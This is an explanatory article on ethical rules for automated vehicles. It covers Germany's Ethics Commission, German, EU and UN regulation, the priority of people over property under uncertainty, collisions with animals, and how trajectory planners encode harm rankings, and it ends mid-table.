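# Ethical rules for self-driving cars: property and people, equal treatment, manufacturer responsibility and human override

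## Where the rules came from and which vehicles they govern

Ethical rules for self-driving cars cover what a car may hit when it can no longer avoid a crash, whether its software may treat one person differently from another, who is responsible for the damage, and when a human may take control. The best-known set comes from Germany, where Alexander Dobrindt, then federal transport minister, proposed three rules in a 2016 interview with the business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche*. Futurism, a technology news site, published them in English. The first reads "property damage takes always precedence of personal injury". The second forbids classifying people, for example by size or age. The third makes the manufacturer liable if something happens.

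Dobrindt meant the first rule to make cars damage property rather than harm people. If a car can only hit a fence or a person, it must hit the fence. The English wording is misleading because "takes precedence" normally means "matters more", so the rule seems to value a parked car above a pedestrian.

Dobrindt offered no rule on when a human may overrule the car, but he insisted that the person behind the wheel stay aware of the road. This suggests he was thinking of cars with a driver. He left the details to an ethics commission.

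### The Ethics Commission

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met on 30 September 2016. Its brief was to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines" for the technology, and it delivered twenty rules in June 2017. The German transport ministry (BMVI) published them with a commentary in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired a group of fourteen. Most were professors of law, philosophy or computing. The group also included a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. Two members were car company executives. Renata Jungo Brüngger was the Daimler board member responsible for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn headed research and development at Volkswagen. Nobody on the list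 held a post with an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims, although much of the text concerns people outside the vehicle.

The industry's two seats are a reason to read the less demanding passages with care. Rule 11, for example, obliges manufacturers to improve systems they have already delivered, but only where this is "technologically possible and reasonable". But the industry members also endorsed rule 10, which shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and public authorities.

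The Commission divided its work among five groups. One of them, led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, dealt with unavoidable harm. The Commission held five plenary sessions, heard outside experts in January 2017 and took test drives in experimental vehicles.

The Commission's rules cover everything Dobrindt had raised, as well as human control, which he had left out. Rule 7 is the property rule, which the Commission extended to animals. Rule 8 holds that no one can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 bans distinctions by personal features such as age or gender, and also bans offsetting, which means justifying harm to one person by the harm it spares others. Rules 10 and 11 deal with manufacturers. Rules 16, 17 and 19 deal with human control. They require that it be clear at any time who has control, that the system almost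 never hand control back to a driver abruptly, and that the vehicle reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency. Many of the other rules deal with data, hacking, central traffic control, self-learning software and driver training.

The BMVI report acknowledges that in 2017 no vehicle had enough information to predict reliably who would be harmed in a crash, and how. The Commission's members still judged textbook cases because they expected the technology to catch up.

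### A positive balance of risks

Rule 2 sets a condition that comes before all questions about particular crashes. The state may license driving systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The Commission called this a positive balance of risks. Under Rule 3, if the balance is positive, accidents that technology cannot prevent are no argument against allowing the vehicles on the road. Under Rule 6, introducing them may then be ethically mandatory, although a legal duty to use them would be questionable.

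The expected harm with driving systems on a given set of roads must be lower than with human drivers on the same roads. The Commission did not specify how to measure harm (such as by deaths, injuries or harm per kilometre), how much lower it must be, or which human drivers to use for comparison. It also asked for a promise of less harm, so the comparison relies on a forecast made before anyone has long experience with the system.

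Risk can shift from one group to another even when the total falls. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 20 of them cyclists, and that driving systems would injure 70, 30 of them cyclists. The overall balance would be positive, but cyclists would be worse off. A regulator who took the rules together could hardly consider only the total, since rule 2 also puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and rule 5 calls for as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The Commission did not say how much extra risk to cyclists would be too much.

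### Levels of automation and who is in charge

Whether a rule about how "the car" behaves makes sense depends on who is driving. Engineers and regulators rate automation on a scale from Level 0, with no sustained automation, to Level 5. The description of Levels 2 to 5 below is based on The Star's *UN* (2024), a news report on the preparation of the UN rules.

| Level | What the technology does | Who is in charge |
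|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the traffic throughout |
| 3 | Drives by itself in some conditions | The driving system while it is on; the human can step in at any time and must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives by itself in some conditions and needs no quick human rescue | The driving system; people in the vehicle need not be ready to intervene |
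| 5 | Drives by itself everywhere | The driving system |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the technology only assists, and the human is still the driver if the car hits someone. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has what regulators call an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. The Commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, but its rules on handing over control matter most at Level 3, where a person may look away from the road but must remain available. In the table, "in charge" means in control of the vehicle, which does not by itself determine who is legally responsible.

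At Levels 3 and 4, the system can drive only within its operating domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. These can include road type, rain, snow, fog, light, time of day and geographical area. For example, a driverless shuttle might be designed for mapped city streets in dry weather. If heavy snow begins, the shuttle has left its operating domain, even if it is still on its route, and it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The domain also matters ethically. Rule 5 lists restricting vehicles to controllable traffic environments as one way to prevent dilemmas from arising, and a manufacturer that defines the domain narrowly will face fewer of them.

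Within that domain, a driving system repeats the same steps many times a second. Perception software takes raw data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and produces a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type, such as cyclist, van or cardboard box. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software then generates possible paths for the vehicle, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. Every step is an estimate, so a rule about what to hit has to work with probabilities. Some developers now replace the whole chain with a single AI model. In October 2026, Japan told UN regulators that it is hard to see how such models reach a decision and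 that investigators may have trouble finding the cause of a crash, according to a summary of its paper in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations.

### From advice to law in Germany and the EU

The Commission's twenty rules were advice to a minister and have no legal force of their own. Manufacturers could ignore them until legislators wrote parts of them into law.

In March 2017, some three months before the Commission reported, the Bundestag passed Germany's first statute on automated driving, an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that covers Level 3. It lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic while the system drives, provided they remain ready to take over.

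The Act on Autonomous Driving followed in July 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first national framework for Level 4. The act allows vehicles to operate without a driver in designated areas, as long as a technical supervisor can switch off the driving system or approve certain manoeuvres over a stable data connection. The supervisor must be a natural person. The act also made shortened versions of two of the Commission's rules binding: protecting human life has the highest priority among the interests at stake, and the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

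The act is less detailed than the Commission text it was modelled on. Kriebitz and colleagues object that it does not define a personal characteristic, leaving unclear whether crossing against a red light is one, and does not settle whether the number of people at risk may count. Lütge, one of the three, had sat on the Commission and so had a stake in its fuller text, but any reader can see the gaps in the act. The three also regard the act as a proof of concept that legislators will have to amend, since the need for a stable mobile connection keeps the vehicles out of remote areas and the provisions suit company and public fleets better than private owners.

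EU law began to cover the subject a year later with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It sets out what an authority must check before a manufacturer may sell a vehicle model, a process called type approval. The regulation took effect on 15 September 2022 and binds every Member State directly. It applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. Level 3 cars fall under a separate UN regulation on lane keeping. Member States still decide how approved vehicles may operate on their roads.

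The EU text gives priority to human life and bans weighing personal characteristics, in wording close to the German act, and adds a provision for people outside the vehicle. It also includes a requirement similar to the positive balance of risks. A risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is slightly weaker than the Ethics Commission's requirement, because a driving system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass. It is also more precise, because it ties the comparison to the operating domain, so a slow shuttle bus cannot be approved by comparing it with traffic on a country road at night.

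For its first years, manufacturers could use the regulation only under a small-series scheme, which capped registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, supplies the technical requirements for lifting that cap for valet parking, but not for robotaxis or hub-to-hub lorries. It limits parking systems to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path. Legislators can require this at parking speed, which leaves little need to rank harms.

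### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice on the same technical requirements because the world's car markets are split between two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in the others, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such recognition. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover Level 3 and above and leave driver assistance to other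 rules.

In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet law anywhere. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and under the treaty procedure it enters into force after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. With 62 parties, it would take thirteen objections to stop it, which is improbable after a unanimous vote in which more than half of them took part. A single country can still opt out for itself. Reports from the day of the vote differed on when the rules would take effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, gave "roughly one month", while an official of the responsible UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027.

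Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted to enter Global Technical Regulation 26 in the treaty's register, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation has existed since that day, but registration alone changes nothing on the road. Each party is expected to start its own process for taking the text into national law, as the US road safety agency explained in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and a party that cannot do so gives notice with the reason. The regulation therefore has no common date of effect. The law firm Sidley Austin, in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly never write it into federal regulations. NHTSA has meanwhile begun to revise its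 voluntary guidance, with a comment period that runs to July 2027.

The UN requirements that Sidley quotes from the January 2026 draft do not rank harms. The driving system "shall not cause a collision", and where a collision is unavoidable it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Injuring a person is presumably more severe than bending a fence, but the quoted requirements do not specify by how much, and they contain neither the priority of life nor the ban on considering personal characteristics that German and EU law spell out. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists the changes that regulators made before the vote, which concern numbering, fallback and data recording. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures asked for animals to count as road users. Other experts wondered whether vehicles would then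 have to respond to insects, and the group put off the question.

The UN instruments instead require a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence with which the manufacturer shows that its system is free of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on performance after the sale. An approval authority reading the safety case could ask how the planning software treats people and property, but the wording Sidley quotes contains no fixed ranking by which to judge the answer.

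The UN's safety standard also differs from the German one. According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This can be harder to meet than the German standard because human drivers as a whole include drunk, tired and distracted ones. If human drivers as a whole injured ten people over some distance and careful drivers injured six over the same distance, a system that injured eight would have a positive balance of risks but fall short of the UN standard. The strictness of the UN standard depends partly on manufacturers, who are to explain how they determine what a careful driver would do. The guidance does not presume that any one method is better than another.

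### China

China helped lead the drafting of the global regulation and is now preparing its own binding version. It issued ethics guidelines on driving automation in 2025, but the legal force will come from a mandatory national standard. That standard was complete and awaiting approval in late June 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). It incorporates the core of the UN text and adds detail where the UN left room: separate minimum safety requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, user instruction to prevent misuse, and a uniform set of test scenarios. The newspaper lists no order of priority between people and property among these additions. If the standard follows that outline, it will give Chinese regulators more to measure than the UN instruments do, but no more guidance on whom or what a car should hit.

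## Damage to property before injury to people

Germany's rules rank what a car may hit, and the property rule is the part of that ranking a driving system would use most often. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, a legal study of dilemmas in automated driving, points out that crash software will normally serve to avoid or limit property damage and injuries, and will have to choose between lives only in exceptional cases. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, thinks it will be hard to find anyone who argues against the property rule. The rule gives clear answers when the outcome of each manoeuvre is certain, but on a real road the software has only probabilities, which make the rule much harder to apply.

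### Rule 7 and the Road Traffic Act

Rule 7 of the Ethics Commission applies to hazardous situations that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution. It states that "the protection of human life enjoys top priority" over other legally protected interests. It therefore requires manufacturers, "within the constraints of what is technologically feasible", to program the systems to "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this can prevent personal injury.

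The binding version is section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, as amended). It requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must take account of their importance, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority" (Kirchmair's translation).

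Kirchmair writes that the legislature implemented rule 7 directly. This is true of the rule's general part, but the act leaves out its practical instruction. Suppose a car must either scrape along a row of parked cars or break a pedestrian's wrist. Rule 7 requires it to scrape the cars. The act only requires the system to consider how important health and property are, because nobody's life is at stake. A German court would probably give priority to the pedestrian's wrist, since the constitution protects life and physical integrity in the same sentence. It is less clear whether the court would also consider preventing a bruise more important than preventing €30,000 of property damage, as rule 7 does.

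The act also omits animals, and its ranking of harms does not apply to Level 3 cars. Section 1a, which governs those cars, lists six technical requirements, none of which ranks harms.

### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human life is the highest good. BMVI calls it a *summum bonum* with "unconditional priority" when harm is unavoidable.
2. Money can repair or replace property. It cannot bring back the dead, and often it cannot undo an injury. The Commission did not spell this premise out, but it did describe simple property damage as "calculable".
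3. If a car must harm one of two things, it should harm the one that ranks lower and that someone can replace.
4. Property must therefore yield to people.

The argument is weakest where it moves from life to injury, because its first premise concerns death while its conclusion covers every injury, however slight. A bruise heals within a week or two, but the owner of a burnt-out workshop may need years to recover. A defender therefore needs a further premise, that a person's body always ranks above property, so nobody may harm it even slightly to protect someone else's belongings. That is plausible when the harm is deliberate and certain, but much less plausible for the tiny risks that people impose on each other whenever they drive.

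### Strict priority and its price

The words "unconditional" and "always" in the Commission's commentary suggest strict priority, an ordering in which any difference in injury outweighs every difference in property damage. For each manoeuvre m that the car can still carry out, let I(m) be the expected injury and D(m) the expected property damage in euros. "Expected" means that the software multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. Strict priority then means:

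m is better than n if I(m) < I(n), or if I(m) = I(n) and D(m) < D(n).

The system minimises expected injury first and compares property damage only between manoeuvres that tie.

Suppose a self-driving car can either swerve into an empty parked car, which will certainly cause €30,000 of damage and hurt nobody, or brake in its lane, which damages nothing but leaves a 1% chance of bruising a pedestrian. The expected number of bruises is 0 if it swerves and 0.01 if it brakes. Under strict priority for people over property, the car must swerve. Across a hundred such cases, this would cause €3 million of damage to prevent, on average, one bruise.

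If the chance of a bruise falls to one in a million, the expected injury from braking is 0.000001. The car still swerves, as it would for any probability above zero, and preventing one bruise now costs an average of €30 billion.

Two options will hardly ever carry exactly the same estimated risk of injury, because the estimates run to many decimal places. If property damage matters only when those risks are equal, it will in practice almost never affect the car's choice. The car might wreck a parked van because the risks differ in the ninth decimal place, a difference far smaller than the error in the estimates.

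The same reasoning would forbid almost all driving, because every trip carries some risk of injury and a car in a garage carries almost none. If punctuality, fares and convenience rank below physical safety, as property does, strict priority permits only trips that prevent more injury than they risk, such as a drive to hospital. It would also require a car on the road to slow from 30 km/h to 29 km/h wherever that was even slightly safer, and then to 28 km/h for the same reason.

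A defender of rule 7 can reply that it covers only hazardous situations, not ordinary driving. The Commission certainly did not want to ban driving. Rule 3 accepts some residual risk, and in a passage on human control BMVI states that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". But a driving system estimates the risk of collision many times a second, and the estimate can rise gradually from almost zero. Someone has to choose the level at which a situation counts as hazardous, and in doing so decides that other considerations may outweigh smaller risks.

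Counting only certain harm would avoid the problem. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) does this in a logical model of the German rule, which permits only the actions with the fewest certain deaths. If four actions will certainly kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the rule permits only the two that will kill 5. Ordinary driving is permissible because a normal trip does not make anyone's death certain. But a manoeuvre with a 99% chance of killing a pedestrian also counts as causing no deaths, so the car could choose it to save a fence. The model also ignores injuries.

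Uncertainty also affects the rule before the car plans any manoeuvre, when the software identifies what is in front of it. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) examines neural networks that label camera images. Such a network might give a patch of the image a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. Standard software picks the likelier label. The paper describes an alternative that weights each kind of mistake by its severity. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the label "street" has an expected severity of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and "dog" has one of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the software picks "dog".

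They suggest that engineers could implement rule 7 by having the software treat overlooking a person as much worse than a false alarm. With only two labels, if overlooking a person is R times as bad as a false alarm, the software should assume a person whenever the probability of one is above 1/(1 + R). This threshold is 1% for R = 99 and about one in a million for R of a million. Strict priority makes R infinite, so the car would have to brake for every shadow that might conceivably be a person. Chan and colleagues object that nobody would introduce such an impractical car, so it could never deliver the reduction in harm that rule 2 demands.

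### Thresholds and exchange rates

A workable rule has to disregard very small risks of injury or weigh them against other things. One way to disregard them is to set a threshold probability of injury, below which the system treats the risk as zero and compares property damage. A related idea, a maximum acceptable risk, is one of the five principles behind the planning software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

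With a threshold of one in 10,000, the car in the example swerves when the chance of a bruise is 1% and brakes in its lane when the chance is one in a million. But if a large fleet faces the one-in-a-million choice ten million times a year, about ten people a year will be bruised to protect property. A slight increase in risk that crosses the threshold also switches the car from protecting even a hubcap from a scratch to avoiding the injury however much property is damaged. Regulators would need separate thresholds for bruises, broken bones and deaths.

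An exchange rate instead puts a price on injury, and the system minimises the total of property damage and priced injury. At an invented rate of €3,000 per bruise, a 1% chance of a bruise costs €30, far less than €30,000 in property damage, so the car brakes in its lane. Small risks still count, and their weight rises gradually with their probability. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) proposes value-of-life estimates from medicine as a possible starting point, on the grounds that such decisions need a numerical basis.

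With an exchange rate between injury and property damage, a self-driving car would no longer always put people before property. At €3,000 per bruise, it would knowingly bruise a pedestrian to save a €30,000 car, which rule 7 forbids. At €3 million per death, it would kill someone to save cargo worth €4 million.

| Chance of a bruise if the car brakes in its lane | Strict priority | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | €3,000 per bruise |
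|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Wreck the parked car | Wreck the parked car | Bruise the pedestrian |
| 1% | Wreck the parked car | Wreck the parked car | Accept the risk |
| One in a million | Wreck the parked car | Accept the risk | Accept the risk |

Someone must also decide how much weight to give injury relative to property damage. Between June 2019 and November 2020, Chan and colleagues asked the public how serious it would be for a car to confuse one kind of object with another, and collected 5,045 ratings. The answers differed significantly depending on whether people judged as passengers or as road users outside the car, and some respondents found the task too complicated for non-experts. A survey can therefore supply numbers for these weights, but they depend on whose position respondents take and how well they understand the question.

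Combining the two repairs is probably the closest software can come to rule 7. The system would use an exchange rate while injury is unlikely or slight, and ignore property once serious injury becomes likely. There would still be a sudden jump, but at a point where few people would want property to count. The German act leaves more room for this than rule 7 does, because it puts only life at the top and lets the system weigh lesser injuries by their importance. But the act contains no figures. Kirchmair argues that a law for software has to include numbers, and that without them manufacturers keep a great deal of freedom over how their cars crash.

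### Road tankers and power failures

The Commission concedes in its BMVI report that a general preference for property damage is doubtful if the damage could cause a road tanker to spill oil or a metropolitan region's power grid to collapse. In both cases, the car hits property and people are harmed later as a result.

Suppose a car can either hit a cyclist, whose arm it will break, or run into the side of a parked tanker. The tanker is property, so under a simple reading of rule 7, the car should hit it. But that would spill oil across the road, which may cause a pile-up that injures five people. If the chance of a pile-up is 10%, the expected number of injuries is 0.5, lower than the one certain injury to the cyclist. At 30% it is 1.5, and hitting the tanker is the worse choice. These comparisons assume that the injuries are equally serious and that injuries to different people may be added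 up, and the second assumption is disputed.

People still rank above property in this example. It is a mistake to judge a manoeuvre by the first thing the car hits. The Commission also recognised that nobody can consistently minimise personal injury without estimating the consequences of property damage. But a car would have to make that estimate in a fraction of a second, without information on what is in the tank, whether its wall will hold or how the drivers behind will react.

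The power failure also exposes a problem with the risk threshold, which makes the rule usable in ordinary traffic but fails when a crash spreads small risks over a whole city. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crashing into a substation, and the crash cuts off electricity for a million people. Each of them then has a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury, perhaps at a junction without traffic lights or because a medical device at home has stopped. That amounts to ten expected serious injuries, but if the car applied a threshold of one in 10,000 to each person separately, it would ignore all of them.

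The Commission kept the rule anyway because it preferred a feasible solution with the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases to a better one that the technology could not yet deliver. This is a sensible defence of a rule of thumb, since cars are far more likely to hit fences than substations. But it fits badly with the next passage of the commentary, where the Commission says that property damage is "always" preferable to personal injury. That passage concerns "appraisable consequential damage", so the Commission may have meant "always" to cover only cases in which someone can assess the consequences.

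In the explanatory memorandum to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), the government named rule 7 as the source of the priority of life. It rejected rules for individual dilemmas because any such list would have gaps, and considered a general rule the better framework for programming. The variety of possible cases had instead led the Commission to doubt general rules.

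The Commission's defence also depends on the technology of 2017 and weakens as prediction improves. Even without perfect forecasts, software could recognise many tankers by their shape and hazard plates, and maps could mark substations. A short list of objects that the software must not treat as ordinary property would cover the Commission's own examples, though not every dangerous object on the road.

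### Animals

Rule 7 mentions animals and property together, but the commentary separates them. BMVI reasons that humans have a duty to protect animals from harm because animals can feel, although animals cannot have the same status as humans. It therefore ranks people first, "highly developed animals" second and simple property last. German civil law similarly applies the provisions on property to animals where appropriate, but gives animals a status of their own.

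The Commission did not define "highly developed". A dog surely qualifies and a hedgehog may. The UN experts who put off the question of insects had the same difficulty deciding where to draw the line. A bigger problem is that animals take precedence over property only if "personal injury can be ruled out". Strictly speaking, it never can be, because hard braking and swerving always carry some risk for the people in the car. The protection of animals therefore needs a risk threshold too, or it will never apply.

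Suppose a dog runs into the road 15 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h, with a human driver 10 metres behind. On a dry road, full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 12 metres if the system reacts at once, and the dog survives. But the driver behind needs about a second to react and covers 14 metres in that time. Even if he then brakes just as hard, he hits the first car at about 28 km/h, which could injure people's necks. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver behind can avoid hitting it, but it hits the dog at more than 35 km/h.

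Rule 7 requires the gentler braking, and the dog will probably die. The driver behind was following too closely, but the rule makes no exception for that. If he were 30 metres back, full braking would cause no collision, and the car should spare the dog. At 13 metres, he would hit the car at about 14 km/h, with a small chance of injury. Under strict priority, the car would still have to sacrifice the dog, whereas a risk threshold might allow it to brake fully and save the dog. If the car could instead steer gently into an empty parked car with practically no risk to anyone, it would have to do so under the Commission's ranking, however expensive the parked car was.

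This assumes that the software has correctly identified a dog. If there is a 5% chance that the object is a small child, full braking may be the better choice for people as well.

Real collisions with animals have so far provided little evidence of how driving systems rank harms. In May 2023, a driverless Waymo robotaxi killed a small dog in San Francisco (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). According to a company statement in InsideEVs' *‘Folks on the Sidewalk Started Yelling’*, the system correctly identified the dog, which had run out from behind a parked vehicle, but "was not able to avoid contact". The statement mentions neither a following car nor an alternative manoeuvre. The car may have had too little distance to stop, in which case no ranking of harms would have prevented the collision.

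In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in the same city. Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the car had stopped for passengers and the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". At that speed, stopping again would have endangered hardly anyone, so strict priority, a threshold and an exchange rate all favour stopping. The important question is whether the car detected the cat, and Waymo did not respond when Mission Local asked to review the video.

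A Waymo car later hit another dog, which was reportedly injured so badly that it had to be put down, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. Human drivers kill animals too, mostly without publicity. In a press report stored in the AI Incident Database, a spokeswoman for the city's animal care agency says cars kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco each year. The city keeps no count, so these three collisions cannot show whether robotaxis are more or less dangerous to animals than human drivers.

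## Writing a ranking of harms into driving software

Engineers must build a threshold or an exchange rate into the planner, the part of the software that picks the vehicle's path, before it can affect what a car does. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, distinguish three levels of planning. Mission planning chooses the route, behavioural planning decides on manoeuvres such as a lane change, and motion planning works out the exact path over the next few seconds. A ranking of harms belongs mainly in motion planning, though a cautious decision at a higher level, such as staying behind a cyclist, may mean the car never has to use it.

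### How a planner picks a path

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published the code of the planner they describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, so anyone can follow its steps:

1. The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed. They differ in how far the car moves to the side and how fast it goes.
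2. A neural network predicts where every other road user will be at each moment, as a most likely position surrounded by a cloud of less likely ones.
3. For each path, the planner calculates the probability that the car will hit each road user.
4. It estimates how badly the collision would injure the people on each side and multiplies this by the probability. The product is the risk.
5. It sorts the paths by whether their risks are acceptable, scores the best group and sends the path with the lowest cost to the steering and brakes. After one time step it starts again.

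Step 3 can be simplified to save computing time. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) draw one box around the car and another around the most likely position of the other road user. If the boxes do not overlap, they set the probability of a collision to zero. If the boxes overlap, they measure the distance D between the two centres in standard deviations of the prediction and set the probability to e^(−D²/2), which is 61% at one standard deviation and 14% at two. But this method assigns no risk to a cyclist whom the car is predicted to miss by ten centimetres, even if the prediction could easily be off by a metre.

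For step 4, the Munich team starts from the change of speed that a crash forces on each party:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. An S-shaped curve turns this into a harm value between 0 and 1:

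H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The team fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The value of c_area depends on where the impact lands. H follows the probability of an injury of grade 3 (serious) or above on a six-point medical scale. A bruise therefore counts for very little, and a death counts the same as a badly broken leg. The team deliberately left out age and gender. The model also omits property damage, so it does not distinguish damage to a fence from damage to an electricity substation.

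The risk to a road user changes over the several seconds it takes to drive a path, and the planner keeps only the highest value. A cyclist who faces a 1% risk for three seconds therefore counts the same as one who faces it for an instant.

### Constraint, cost term or ranking

Engineers can put an ethical rule, such as staying at least 1.5 metres away from cyclists, into this process as a hard constraint, a cost term or a ranking.

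If the rule is written as a hard constraint, the software rejects every path that comes closer than the rule allows. An inspector can check this easily, but in a narrow street there may be no path left. A machine that is not allowed to accept any risk then stops moving, which engineers call the "freezing robot problem". In a dilemma, where an ethical rule matters most, every path breaks the constraint, so it gives no guidance on which to choose.

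If the rule is written as a penalty term, it adds a penalty for every centimetre of missing clearance. The planner then always finds an answer, but a large enough saving in time can outweigh the cyclist's safety. A ranking prevents this by comparing paths first on clearance and then on time, but like any strict priority, it needs a threshold to be workable.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, proposed a cost function in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, which appeared in 2014. The cost of a path X is the expected severity s of its possible outcomes x:

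f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

In his example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which means a severe crash for one vehicle, or hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for two. It can also try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash for both vehicles but causes no harm if the bus corrects its course.

Changing the severity function s can change what the car does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate crash scores 3 per vehicle and a severe one 8, and that the bus corrects its course 10% of the time. Driving off the bridge then scores 8, the head-on crash 6 and squeezing past 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. The car chooses the lowest score, so it hits the bus. If a severe crash scores only 5, the totals are 5, 6 and 9, and the car drives off the bridge. Choosing the severity function is the hardest moral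 task, and calculating the probabilities is, as Goodall wrote, the hardest technical one.

Goodall therefore proposed three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists agree on open rules, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. The car brakes and takes evasive action where the rules conflict or do not apply. In the second, a neural network learns from recorded and simulated crashes and near-crashes that people have scored as more or less ethical, and the agreed rules still limit what it may do. In the third, the software explains its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall wanted these explanations because a manufacturer could otherwise hide a preference for its own passengers inside a network, where only years of crash statistics would reveal it.

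### The Munich planner's cost function

The Munich planner combines a maximum acceptable risk with a cost function. If at least one collision-free path stays below that maximum, the planner adds up the costs of risk, travel time and comfort and picks the path with the lowest total. If no such path exists, it minimises the cost of risk alone. Engineers could treat property damage like travel time and comfort, which would come close to the workable version of the property rule.

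The cost of risk has four parts:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk of all road users, including the people in the car.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M is the worst injury that anyone could suffer on this path, however improbable it is. The planner raises it to a power γ of at least 1, which shrinks it.
- J_R is a deduction for road users who are responsible for the danger.

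The weights w set the importance of each part. A person can bear responsibility for breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle, or having room to avoid the crash, as the rear driver does in a rear-end collision. Responsibility reduces how much that person's risk counts, but never to zero.

The equality part has a side effect. The table shows three paths with invented risks for a passenger and a cyclist, assuming equal weights and the same worst injury.

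| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

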